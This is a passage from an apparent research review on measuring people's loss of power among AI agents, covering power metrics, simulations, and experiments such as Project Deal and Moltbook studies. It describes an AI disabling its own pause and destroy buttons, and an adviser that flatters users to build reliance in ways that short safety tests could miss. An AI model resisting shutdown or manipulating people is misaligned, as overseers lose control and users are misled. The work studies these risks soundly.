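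Passive agents isolate the effect of what the agents do, but it isn't obvious what a passive agent should do. One that abstains leaves the people in full control, while one that keeps its position halves the people's effect. Inaction is also not always safe, as *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out. For instance, an agent that operates the town's flood gate could cause harm by doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) suggests a sensible default action instead, such as following the road, but acknowledges that it is hard to define one that suits every task.

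A good design runs five people alone, ten people together, and five people with five agents. In the ten-person groups, the researcher shifts the positions of only five people. The drop in influence from the first condition to the second is the effect of a larger group, and any further drop in the third is the effect of having agents in the group. Each condition needs several runs because, as *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) explains, the baseline in a world with randomness is a distribution of outcomes.

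### A metric of people's power

People can keep their influence over one decision and still lose control of much else. Heitzig and Potham proposed a broader metric in 2025, based on how many different goals a person could attain. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a revised version from a list of axioms. They intend it as an objective for AI systems, but researchers can also use it to measure what people have lost. For one person, the revised formula is:

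I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum covers every goal *g* that the person might have. C(s, g) is the person's chance of attaining that goal from state *s*, reduced for any delay. A person who can bring about any one of four outcomes with certainty has a power of log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives more credit for reliable control. Suppose a person can choose between two coin tosses, each with two different possible outcomes, so there are four goals the person could reach with probability 1/2. With ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × 1/4 = 1, which gives 0 bits. Choosing between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit. If ζ were 1, both situations would score the same.

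The chances depend on what people know. Suppose one button opens the town's granary and another keeps it shut. A careful person scores 1 bit if the buttons are labelled. Without labels, the person can only guess, so each goal has a chance of 1/2 and the score is −1 bit. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the button determines the outcome whether or not anyone knows which button is which.

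People's ability to reach their goals also depends on what they expect others to do. If everyone expects traffic to keep right, an agent that drives on the left makes many people's goals harder to reach. The 2025 version assumes that people prepare for the worst from the AI, while the 2026 version can use any model of how people behave, including how they adapt to the AI's past actions.

### Adding up power over people and time

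The aggregate power of a group is:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I(s))

This sum is over people, and a larger ξ gives more weight to those with the least power. Suppose Ada and Ben have 1 bit each and ξ = 1. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so P is 0. If Ada drops to 0 bits and Ben rises to 10, their average power rises from 1 bit to 5, but P falls slightly below 0 and would stay below 0 however powerful Ben became.

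This result follows because the axioms require that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, and that adding an all-powerful person leaves it unchanged. Another axiom requires the ranking of two situations to stay the same when everyone's chances fall by the same factor. Heitzig and Potham accept that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

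This protection weakens as the group grows. If three people have 1 bit each, and one loses it while the other two rise to 3 bits, P increases from −0.58 to −0.32. With 100 people who each have 1 bit, ξ must be at least 6.6 to ensure that no gain for the other 99 outweighs one person's loss of that bit.

P also falls as the number of people rises. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each give P = 0, while ten give P = −2.3. This would distort the comparison between five people with agents and ten people without them. Adding log₂ of the number of people removes the difference.

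For power over time, the metric takes P at each future step *k*:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ^k · 2^(−η · P))^ρ]

Here γ is a discount rate, as in the formula for POWER, and E is the average over possible futures. The parameter η penalises periods of low power, and ρ penalises uncertainty. Suppose P is 2 in both of two steps in one case, and 4 then 0 in another. The average P is the same, but without discounting and with η = ρ = 1, the steady case scores 1 and the other scores −0.09, so a period of great freedom doesn't make up for a later takeover.

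The parameters are value judgements, so a study should report each person's power alongside the total. It should also measure the agents' power, since the metric covers only people. Heitzig and Potham give the example of an AI that shares its research with a person who understands only part of it. The person's power rises, but the AI's may rise more.

The metric has little experimental evidence behind it so far. In the 2025 test, a simulated robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way in all five training runs. The simulation included only one person, so the test couldn't show whether the aggregation over people works as intended.

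### When help for one person costs another

A group's total influence can also rise while some members lose influence. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that serve one person in a space shared with others. They call it bystander disempowerment when the assistant leaves another person with less effective empowerment than a reference assistant would in the same place. An assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager could do this to the rest of the team without intending to harm them.

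This was tested in Disempower-Grid, a suite of simulated worlds. A simulated user and a bystander move around a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes, collecting a reward each time they reach a goal. The assistant learns by trial and error either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to help the user reach a goal that it infers. The bystander's interests play no part in the assistant's training. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 generated layouts per row.

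| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The range from 27% to 96% depends on both the assistant's objective and its abilities. The two objectives gave similar results when the assistant could only move adjacent boxes, but very different results when it could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The other assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop those movements.

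The results also depend on the layout. In another set of 110 layouts, where people had to pick up a key before their goal counted, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106. Training the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and had no significant effect in the rest, but it reduced the user's reward.

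The 96% figure is much better evidence than the figures near 50%. By the paper's definition, any loss above zero counts as disempowerment. If the researchers applied no further threshold, an assistant with no systematic effect would produce a loss in about half of the layouts by chance. The layout generator also places boxes around the user to create a need for help, so the percentages don't show how common the problem is in ordinary shared spaces.

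Whether the bystander counts as disempowered again depends on the baseline. The reference assistant acts at random, so it sometimes moves a box that is trapping the bystander. In one layout, the trained assistant left the bystander boxed into a corner because freeing it never helped the user. This counts as disempowerment compared with a random assistant, but not compared with no assistant. In the last row, the random assistant can itself freeze the bystander, which lowers the baseline for the trained one. A study of a town where only some people own agents should therefore include a run without agents and measure the power of the people who don't own one.

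### Power through advice alone

An agent can reduce a person's power without moving a box or casting a vote. Oberman models an adviser that can only send messages. A person follows its advice in a share ε of rounds, and otherwise does what they had planned. That share changes over time:

next ε = (1 − δ) · ε + η · (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the current message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. This η is unrelated to the one in the power metric. For example, ε rises for a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right, even if the driver's goals never change.

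Suppose the adviser receives approval in each round, and people who rely on it more also approve of it more. It can give the most helpful answer, or a flattering one that lowers its approval by 0.1 in that round. If ε starts at zero, the flattering answer raises it by 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval to every later round. Each round counts 5% less than the one before. Flattery in the first round therefore gains the adviser about 0.097 in later approval over a 15-round session, slightly less than the 0.1 it loses, but 0.102 over a 16-round session. Flattering in the first round becomes the better strategy only at 16 rounds, so a safety test with shorter conversations could miss this behaviour.

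Oberman measures the loss against what the person could have achieved alone from the start. It has two parts, minus a credit for any help the adviser actually gives:

- **Displacement.** The adviser has already steered the person into a worse situation, for example by talking Ada into selling her mill.
- **Lost guarantee.** The person can no longer secure as much if the adviser turns against them.

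Suppose Ada would earn 1 credit a round by herself and follows advice 60% of the time. A hostile adviser could cut her earnings to 0.4 credits, so that is all she is guaranteed. If a kind adviser always recommends what she would have done anyway, she still earns 1. The 0.6 credits she earns above her guarantee offset the 0.6 drop in the guarantee, so her total loss is zero, even though the adviser could still take 60% of her earnings. If Cora's unused veto counts as power, this unused ability should too, so a study needs to report the guarantee as well as the result.

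The two parts also need different safeguards, though neither safeguard gets the mill back. An enforced limit on ε limits how much of the guarantee is lost. Keeping sessions short enough, and erasing the built-up reliance after each one, removes the incentive to flatter.

These theorems describe a deliberately simple model and use no data from real people. The model may exaggerate the loss because people in it can't use the advice to make a better plan of their own, and it may understate the loss because their unaided skill never declines. A researcher could estimate ε by occasionally replacing the adviser's recommendation with an equally good alternative and recording how often people's choices also change. Retesting people without the adviser at the end would show whether their unaided skill had declined.

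### Delegation that people can take back

Someone who asks an agent to vote for them has less direct influence that day, but may not have lost any power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose influence and have no realistic way ever to regain it, so temporary delegation and short interruptions of control don't qualify.

A formal right to take control back isn't enough. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people can keep authority in name while they rely on automated suggestions, and that very frequent requests for approval may lead them to approve without thinking. People must also be able to leave without losing too much. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that users should be able to end an agent's authority without closing the account it acts on. Likewise, people in a simulated town should be able to dismiss an agent without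 giving up their home or vote.

Some of an agent's actions remain in effect after people dismiss it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) distinguishes between limiting an agent beforehand, stopping it while it acts and reversing what it did. It notes that an action can be reversed only if the original operation preserved what the reversal needs. For example, Ada can dismiss the agent that sold her mill, but she can get the mill back only if the sale allowed for cancellation.

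The metric of people's power can miss this kind of dependence because it counts what people achieve with an AI's help as their own power. Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. It usually disables the destroy button, since destruction would end its help for good. In one numerical example, where its help adds 10 bits to a person's power, it allows pausing only if the chance that the person will pause it at each step is below about 1 in 11. Heitzig and Potham propose that the calculation account for the risk that the AI fails or becomes corrupted, so that dependence on it lowers the score. A researcher who only wants to measure dependence can calculate people's power with and without the AI.

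The most direct test of whether people can regain their influence is to have them take control back. The researcher saves the simulated town after a month of delegation and continues it in two versions, one where the delegation goes on and one where people dismiss their agents and act for themselves. Suppose that in the group of five people and five agents, a shift of 10 by the people moved the outcome by 5 before they delegated and by 0 during the delegation. If the same shift moves the outcome by 5 again after they dismiss their agents, they have recovered their influence over that decision. If it moves the outcome by only 3, their influence is still 2 below its original level.

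A test of whether people can regain influence should include a version where everyone withdraws their delegation at once. One person may easily get a vote back while the rest of the system keeps running, but a town that has delegated everything may have nobody left who knows how to run the council. If people fail to recover their influence within the run, the loss isn't necessarily permanent, because they might succeed with more time. The researcher can be sure it is permanent only if the rules of the simulated world make recovery impossible.

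## Experiments with people and agents together

Experiments that add people to a simulated society tend to be small and short, because researchers have to recruit and pay the participants and get them all online at the same time. Three studies published in 2026 examine who decides what a group calls something, who wins a game of accusation, and who gets the better price.

### Whose description a group adopts

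Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had groups of 24 players describe the same picture for 40 rounds. The picture was a tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces that can pass for various animals, people or objects. In each round, the software paired the players at random, and each wrote one English sentence about the figure. Both partners then saw the two sentences and a score for how similar their meanings were, and the score determined their pay. There was no correct description, so players earned more only by matching their partners. They knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not how many.

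The agents ran on the model Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Final agreement in the table is the average similarity between the players' descriptions in the last round, adjusted for individual habits of phrasing. (The values for 3 and 12 agents come from the percentage changes in the paper.)

| Agents | People | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.751 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.534 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.594 |
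| 18 | 6 | 0.725 |

Agreement was high whether groups had few agents or many, but they agreed on different words. The group with three agents settled on words like "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 used words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical". In groups with eight or more agents, people moved further towards the agents' initial descriptions than the agents moved towards the people's.

Chen and colleagues explain the dip in the middle as competition between the descriptions used by people and by agents. The agents share a base model, so their descriptions were alike before the first round, and those descriptions changed less than people's did. When there are three agents and 21 people, the agents nearly always meet people and do best by adapting to them. When there are 18 agents, 78% of a person's partners are agents, so people do best by adapting. In between, people and agents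 each meet enough of their own group to keep using their own description.

Part of the dip in agreement comes from the changing mix of people and agents. Suppose all the people use one description, all the agents use another, and nobody ever changes. The only pairs that disagree are then those with one person and one agent, which make up 23% of possible pairs with three agents, 46% with eight, 52% with twelve and 39% with eighteen. Agreement would therefore fall and then recover as the number of agents rose. This doesn't explain why three agents raised agreement above the all-human level, or why agreement was lowest with eight agents instead of twelve.

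Those details may be due to chance. The study had 127 participants in eight conditions, with one group per condition, so its very small p-values can reflect only variation within groups. In another condition, eight agents ran on a smaller model, and agreement was 0.725 instead of 0.534. That difference is almost as large as the range in the table, so either the model matters about as much as the number of agents, or single groups vary a lot.

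The paper also reports that agents with a third of the seats contributed 60.7% of the final words. This measure adjusts for the number of seats, so 50% would mean that the average agent and the average person contributed equally. At 60.7%, the average agent used the words that lasted about one and a half times as often as the average person did in the first rounds after those words appeared. In raw counts, people as a group probably still used them more.

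In that group, the same score was only about 36% for ideas, measured as clusters of similar descriptions, so people led on content even though agents led on wording. With 18 agents, the score for ideas was 100%, meaning that none of the ideas that lasted had spread through people first, although that group had only six people.

No single agent had to be influential for this to happen. When the researchers scored each player by how often partners moved towards that player's descriptions, agents and people did not differ significantly, whatever share of the players were agents. The agents had influence as a group, and removing one would probably have changed little.

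People in the group with 18 agents agreed less with the final description than those in the group with three. All the participants came from universities in China and wrote in English. If few were native speakers, the agents' fluent phrasing may have appealed to them more than it would to participants elsewhere.

### One person among seven models

*Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies games of Werewolf, each played by one person and seven language models. Two of the eight players are werewolves, who know each other and choose a victim every night. The other six form the good team: four villagers, a seer who can check one player's identity each night, and a witch with one antidote and one poison. By day, the players speak in turn and vote on whom to eliminate. The good team wins by eliminating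 both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up at least half of the survivors.

Twelve people played 20 games in total. The comparison games had the same rules but only models.

| Team the person joined | Wins with the person | Wins in model-only games |
|---|---|---|
| Good team | 7 of 10 | 18 of 20 |
| Werewolves | 8 of 10 | 9 of 20 |

The data can't show whether the two sets of games agree. He and colleagues describe them as directionally consistent, but they could also be read as showing that a person made the good team weaker and the werewolves much stronger. By Fisher's exact test, the p-values for the differences are 0.30 and 0.12, and eight wins in ten games are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

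The selection of players is also a problem. The researchers recruited 20 people and gave them a questionnaire scored from 0 (accommodating) to 100 (persuasive). Only those who scored at least 35 and finished within a set time could play. People generally scored lower than the models, so this rule may have removed the most accommodating people, who seem most likely to lose influence in a group of agents.

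Winning is also a poor measure of influence, because the whole team wins together. In one published game, the person was a villager and spoke sixth, naming player 8 as a suspect. Three models had already pointed to player 8, who was a werewolf, and six of the eight players then voted against it. The person's team won, but the vote would have had the same result if the person had stayed silent and abstained.

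Survival is no better as a measure, because models can survive for less time for different reasons. In the study's games with a human werewolf, the models lasted up to 1.25 rounds less on average than in the comparison games. The person may have been good at getting them eliminated, or the werewolves may have won sooner.

A more direct test would be to replay the day with a neutral speech in place of the person's, as in the earlier Werewolf replays. The seven models can repeat a day even though the person can't.

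### A market run by representatives

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them for a week in December 2025. Each employee had a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers went into the agent's prompt. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees, and one agent bought an employee the same snowboard he already had.

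Anthropic ran four markets in parallel with the same people. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In Runs B and C, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants could watch Runs A and B, but learned only after a survey that Run A was the real one. They then exchanged the goods their agents had traded in Run A, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

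The next table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The price estimates compare sales of the same item across runs.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received by a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid by a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

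The average price was about $20, so these differences are meaningful. Participants in the real market averaged about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases each. At that rate, a person with Haiku would have been about $14 worse off over the week, not counting missed deals. Anthropic warns that the estimated price effects could be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

If the buyer and the seller both switch from Haiku to Opus, the two price effects almost cancel out, and the expected price rises by only 23 cents. Someone with a better model therefore gains mainly at the expense of someone with a worse one, and the price advantage disappears once everyone has upgraded.

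Owners had some control over the result, but less than they may have thought. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave this instruction received about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in the interview.

Everyone had Opus in the real market, so nobody lost money by having a weaker agent. The evidence for the gap comes from Runs B and C, in which no goods changed hands. This hardly affects the comparison of bargaining skill, provided the agents couldn't tell the markets apart. It affects the survey more, because people who rated deals from all four runs knew most of them would never happen.

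Self-selection also affects some findings more than others. The participants were employees of an AI company who had volunteered to let its model trade for them, so the finding that 46% would pay for such a service means little. The comparison between models is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned a model. But the participants were colleagues trading items such as ping-pong balls, and one asked the agent not to seem like a haggler. Companies bargaining for profit might exploit a weak agent much more.

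Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. The scale ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). If the two ends stood for buyer and seller, buyers and sellers who felt cheated would have pulled the average in opposite directions, so it could have stayed near 4 even if there were many of them.

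People also ranked the results of their runs. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. This isn't significantly different from an even split, but if 70% of such people really preferred Opus, a sample of 28 would fail to show a significant difference nearly half the time. Someone might also sensibly prefer the Haiku run because it brought them a book they wanted. The survey is decent evidence that the disadvantage wasn't obvious, but not that people couldn't detect it at all.

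### Testing whether the effects last

None of these experiments directly measures people's long-term power. The name that 24 players give a tangram has no effect after the session ends, eliminations in Werewolf don't carry over to the next game, and Project Deal lasted a week. Each experiment could be extended to test whether an advantage persists or grows.

After the last round of the description game, a researcher could replace the agents with new people and see whether they adopt the triangles or return to the rabbit. In the market, owners could pay for their agent's model out of their earnings. If Opus cost $10 a week more than Haiku, an advantage of $14 would more than cover the difference, and people who couldn't afford Opus in the first week might fall further behind every week. The market could also include the earlier test of taking back control, by having people dismiss their agents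 halfway through.

### Telling people who is an agent

An experiment that mixes people and agents can tell people which players are agents, tell them only that some are, or not tell them at all. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) tested the effect of the label alone in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*. In each group, three people and a simple program repeatedly chose how much of 100 tokens to pay into a shared fund. Some groups believed the program was a human, and others believed it was an AI. The label changed people's contributions by less than 5 tokens in either direction.

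Labels seem to matter more in the description game. People there were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it, except for the six people in the group with 18 agents. The two results are compatible, because Mutzner and colleagues showed players only the group's total, so nobody could tell what the supposed AI had contributed. A label probably has more effect when people can see which actions are the agent's.

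A study that hides the number of agents from people should ask them to guess it. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* did this after 40 rounds of a traffic game. The average guesses were 63%, 67% and 69% when agents held 25%, 50% and 75% of the seats. The first group's guess was far too high, so it would have been wrong to assume that those people knew roughly how many agents they faced.

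Complete secrecy about the agents requires deceiving participants, so they need a full explanation afterwards. Secrecy also changes what the experiment measures, because an agent may get some of its influence from being mistaken for a person. Researchers could measure how much by telling only some groups, chosen at random, about the agents.

### Matching speed and volume

Agents can write much faster than people. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform for live group experiments on which faster models answered so quickly that they dominated the conversation. The developers added a words-per-minute setting to slow them down. Without such a limit, an agent may appear persuasive only because it posts so much.

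Matching the number of messages can still leave an agent writing much more than each person. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) placed one agent in each of 21 games of Mafia, which is much like Werewolf. The software delayed each message by one second per word and steered the agent towards an equal share of the conversation. The agent sent 4.3 messages per daytime phase and the average person sent 4.5. But the agent's messages averaged 10.7 words and people's averaged 4.2, so the agent wrote roughly 2.4 times as much.

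In the experiment by Eckhaus and colleagues, 59.6% of people's guesses about which player was the agent were right. Random guessing among about seven other players would be right only about 15% of the time, so the agent was fairly poorly disguised. Eckhaus and colleagues instead stress that people often failed to spot it.

Slowing agents down isolates the effect of what they write, but agents in real use may not be slowed down. A study of power should ideally test agents both with and without the slowdown, because the difference in their influence is the part that comes from speed.

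### Counting groups

The unit of analysis in these experiments is the group, just as it is the run in a society of agents. Mutzner and colleagues describe their 236 participants as about 40 independent observations for each of six conditions, but the participants played in groups of three, so there were about 13 groups per condition.

Even separate groups may not be independent. The traffic experiment had eight blocks, each with one room of 5 agents, one of 10 and one of 15. Traffic became more lopsided with more agents in all eight blocks. If the blocks were independent, this would happen by chance once in 256 times. But some blocks shared recruitment periods. Counting blocks from the same period as one unit leaves four or two independent units, depending on how broadly a period is defined, and raises the p-value to 1/16 or 1/4.

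People also drop out, and one departure can disrupt the whole group. Only 246 of the 310 people who began the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues finished the group game, partly because the software ended the session for everyone if one person left. The traffic experiment instead repeated an absent person's last choice. This lets the group continue, but the repeated choices don't show how people behave, so the researcher should report how many there were. In the mixed rooms, timeouts accounted for only 93 of 9,360 decisions.

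### Effects that people don't notice

Asking people whether an agent influenced them can miss influence they are unaware of. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, assigned 905 people to three-person teams for a ten-minute discussion, without telling them that some teammates were agents. People were poor at detecting the agents, but agents with a contrarian persona made them feel less safe speaking up and lowered the quality of the discussion, as rated by judges who didn't know which teams had agents. Agents with a supportive persona improved the discussion.

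Group averages can also hide differences between people and agents. In the traffic game, players chose between two identical roads that became slower as more cars used them. Each day, a broadcast named the emptier road but warned that others might switch to it. The agents, all running on one GPT model, nearly always avoided that road, and people gradually learned to take it. In rooms with 15 agents, the average trip took 71 minutes, but people averaged 44 minutes and agents 80. People had the faster trips here because they were driving for themselves. If each agent had been driving for an absent owner, those 15 owners would have had the slow trips and might not have noticed.

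## Comparing simulations with agents in real use

A simulation can support three kinds of claim about agents in real use: a number, a direction of effect or a mechanism. The song-chart experiment described earlier gives an example of each. The number is 0.794, the Gini coefficient of the songs' market shares when agents saw a list ranked by popularity. The direction is that showing popularity made the shares more unequal. The mechanism is that later agents copied earlier ones.

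### What each claim needs

Comparing numerical results requires the closest match between the simulation and the real system. Researchers have to count the same thing in both, over a similar population and a similar length of time. They also need several platforms to establish a typical value, because each platform is only one society and a match with it can easily be an accident. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.776 for upvotes per post over the first 40 days of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. That is very close to the song chart's 0.794, but the chart had 48 songs and Moltbook had 1.3 million posts, more than half of them without an upvote. When the researchers totaled upvotes by agent instead of by post, the Gini coefficient was 0.901.

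To check whether a simulation predicts the direction of an effect correctly, researchers need a change in the real system and something to compare it with. For example, a platform could hide vote counts in a random half of its communities and compare them with the other half. The real system doesn't need to start at the same level of inequality as the simulation.

To show that a mechanism produces an outcome, a researcher needs evidence about the steps that lead to it. To test whether agents copy earlier votes, for example, a researcher could give randomly chosen posts one extra upvote and count the votes that follow. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment that did this on a platform for people, where one upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely.

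A mechanism found in a simulation can also operate in real use, even if it affects concentration in a different direction there. In the simulated freight market, shippers running on the same model preferred the same carrier, but carriers soon filled up and the business spread out. Copies of one model may well share a favourite in a real market too. Whether that concentrates business depends on whether the favourite can run out of capacity.

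### Concentration on Moltbook

Moltbook works much like Reddit. Agents post in communities, comment and vote. They connect through OpenClaw, an open-source program that prompts an agent at intervals to follow instructions from the site.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covered Moltbook's first three and a half days, and *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covered the first twelve. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) mapped who had replied to whom by 2 February. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) ranked the agents separately for each day using PageRank, which gives an agent a high score if other high-scoring agents comment on its posts.

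| Study | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 3.5 days | Posts and comments written | Gini 0.839 |
| Price and colleagues | 12 days | Posts and comments written | Gini 0.861 |
| Price and colleagues | 12 days | Posts written | Gini 0.601 |
| Price and colleagues | 12 days | Upvotes received | Gini 0.992 |
| Hou and Ji | Up to 2 February | Incoming interactions | Top tenth of agents received nearly half |
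| Li and colleagues | One day at a time | PageRank | Leading agents changed from day to day |

The first two rows nearly agree because they measure the same thing. Upvotes are much more concentrated, since a single post can attract an enormous number. The curve behind Hou and Ji's figure counts each replying agent once, however often it replies, which limits how far one agent's count can exceed the others'.

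The results also depend on which accounts the researchers include. About a third of the accounts that Price and colleagues studied only commented. The published counts imply that the Gini of 0.601 includes these accounts with zero posts each, and that it would be about 0.41 without them. Including all 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed at the time, most of them silent, would raise the Gini for activity above 0.99.

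The time window explains how votes can be so concentrated without a lasting elite. Suppose one agent gets 9,000 upvotes on the first day and then leaves. On each of the next eleven days, a different agent gets 100. After twelve days, the first agent still has 89% of all upvotes, although a new agent has led every day since.

Something similar may have happened on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments had stopped posting and commenting at least two days before the 40-day period ended. The leaders may therefore have changed partly because agents left, rather than because those who stayed lost influence. Ranking only the agents active on both days being compared would separate these explanations.

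Li and colleagues also report that the number of dominant agents never reached ten, but their method makes that likely. They ranked the agents by score, found the largest gap between adjacent scores and called every agent above it dominant. In a very skewed ranking, the largest gap is nearly always close to the top.

A more serious problem is that the vote counts behind the 0.992 figure conflict with a larger dataset. Price and colleagues recorded a post with 886,840 upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected far more posts from a period that includes the same twelve days, and none had more than 7,858. Either the platform removed votes in the meantime or one of the collections is badly wrong. Leaving out 16 accounts lowers the Gini from 0.992 to 0.837, so a few suspicious totals can account for much of the result. Upvotes were clearly very unequal, but the exact figure is too unreliable for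 calibrating a simulation.

### Whether popularity fed on itself

Early arrivals on Moltbook received far more upvotes than later ones. Price and colleagues divided the agents into quarters by the time of their first post. The first quarter averaged 1,692 upvotes per agent and the last averaged 1.9, with medians of 21 and 1. This fits the mechanism from the song charts, but early agents also had more time to collect upvotes. An agent that joined on the first day had 24 times as long as one that joined half a day before the end, so exposure time could explain much of the gap between the medians. Counting only the upvotes from each agent's first 24 hours would be a fairer comparison.

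Li and colleagues tested a different mechanism, in which agents learn what is popular and write more of it, and found no sign of it. An agent's next posts were no closer in meaning to its best-scoring posts than they would be with shuffled scores. After commenting on another agent's post, an agent didn't write posts more similar to it either. These tests require agents with many posts, and those agents may also be the most heavily scripted. The tests also don't show whether agents copy one another's votes.

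### How much of the behaviour was human

People could tell their Moltbook agents what to post. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use the timing of posts to estimate how often they did so. An agent left alone wakes on a schedule, so it should post at regular intervals unless a person intervenes.

The measure is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts, divided by the average gap. An agent with four gaps of 4 hours scores 0. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores 1.3. Li classified agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this standard, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

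The first figure is probably too low, because an agent that wakes every four hours but posts only when it has something to post will have irregular gaps between posts even without human involvement. If it posts on a random share *p* of its wake-ups, its expected score is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on a quarter of its wake-ups scores 0.87, and an agent would have to post on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups to count as autonomous.

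The second figure may be too high. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 100 of the most active agents and found irregular timing in 99, but these agents typically acted within four minutes of their last action, and often within a second. That pattern looks like software working in bursts. A person presumably set up the software but didn't type the posts.

Li's main check of the method was a shutdown of about 44 hours after a security breach, when the site reset every agent's login. Irregular agents made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours after the restart, which Li takes as evidence that people were bringing their agents back. But Li also describes the regular agents as returning first. Li also says the site was offline throughout 2 February, but Price and colleagues recorded 7,899 posts that day. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the shutdown can't validate the method.

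Li also traced six themes that had attracted worldwide attention, including claims of consciousness and a religion about crustaceans, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. But if only 15.3% of agents count as autonomous, a random sample of six would contain no autonomous agents 37% of the time.

Account ownership provides better evidence of human involvement. Security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million claimed agents, an average of 88 agents each. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in Li's first collection, almost all on one day. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a single coordinated operation. A Gini coefficient calculated over accounts treats them as four separate agents, so studies of real platforms should group accounts by owner where possible. Simulations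 without owners leave out an important route to power.

Lee and colleagues conclude that Moltbook is valuable for observing interaction at scale, but that its public posts offer limited evidence of the agents' own objectives or autonomy. Moltbook is therefore better suited to testing claims about agents together with their owners than claims about agents alone.

Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to the site's instructions. Enforced limits, such as a cap on posting, changed behaviour immediately, but agents largely ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became an explicit step in the checklist they ran at each wake-up. This supports the finding from simulations that the scaffold can greatly affect how agents behave. However, there was no unaffected group for comparison, so other events at the same time could have contributed.

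### A live arena with a prediction

AITRAP is a public arena that opened in October 2026. Its 22 places run different language models. The models add reasoning steps to shared problems and earn credit, some of it when others build on their work. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* covers the arena's first nine days and tests a prediction that the Gini coefficient of the agents' scores would exceed 0.7.

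| What the Gini measures | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.58 | 0.41 to 0.72 |
| Number of contributions | 0.745 | 0.57 to 0.84 |

The Gini coefficient for score was below the predicted value and the one for number of contributions was above it, but both intervals include 0.7, so neither result is conclusive. The intervals are also calculated as if the agents were independent, although they build on one another's work. With 22 agents, the Gini coefficient can't exceed about 0.95.

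On one platform, scores were less concentrated than contributions. One agent made 33,952 contributions and scored 20,141, while another made only eight and scored 7,782. The paper suggests that taxes and refunds evened out the scores. On Moltbook, upvotes were much more concentrated than posts. Whether rewards are more concentrated than effort therefore depends on how each platform distributes rewards.

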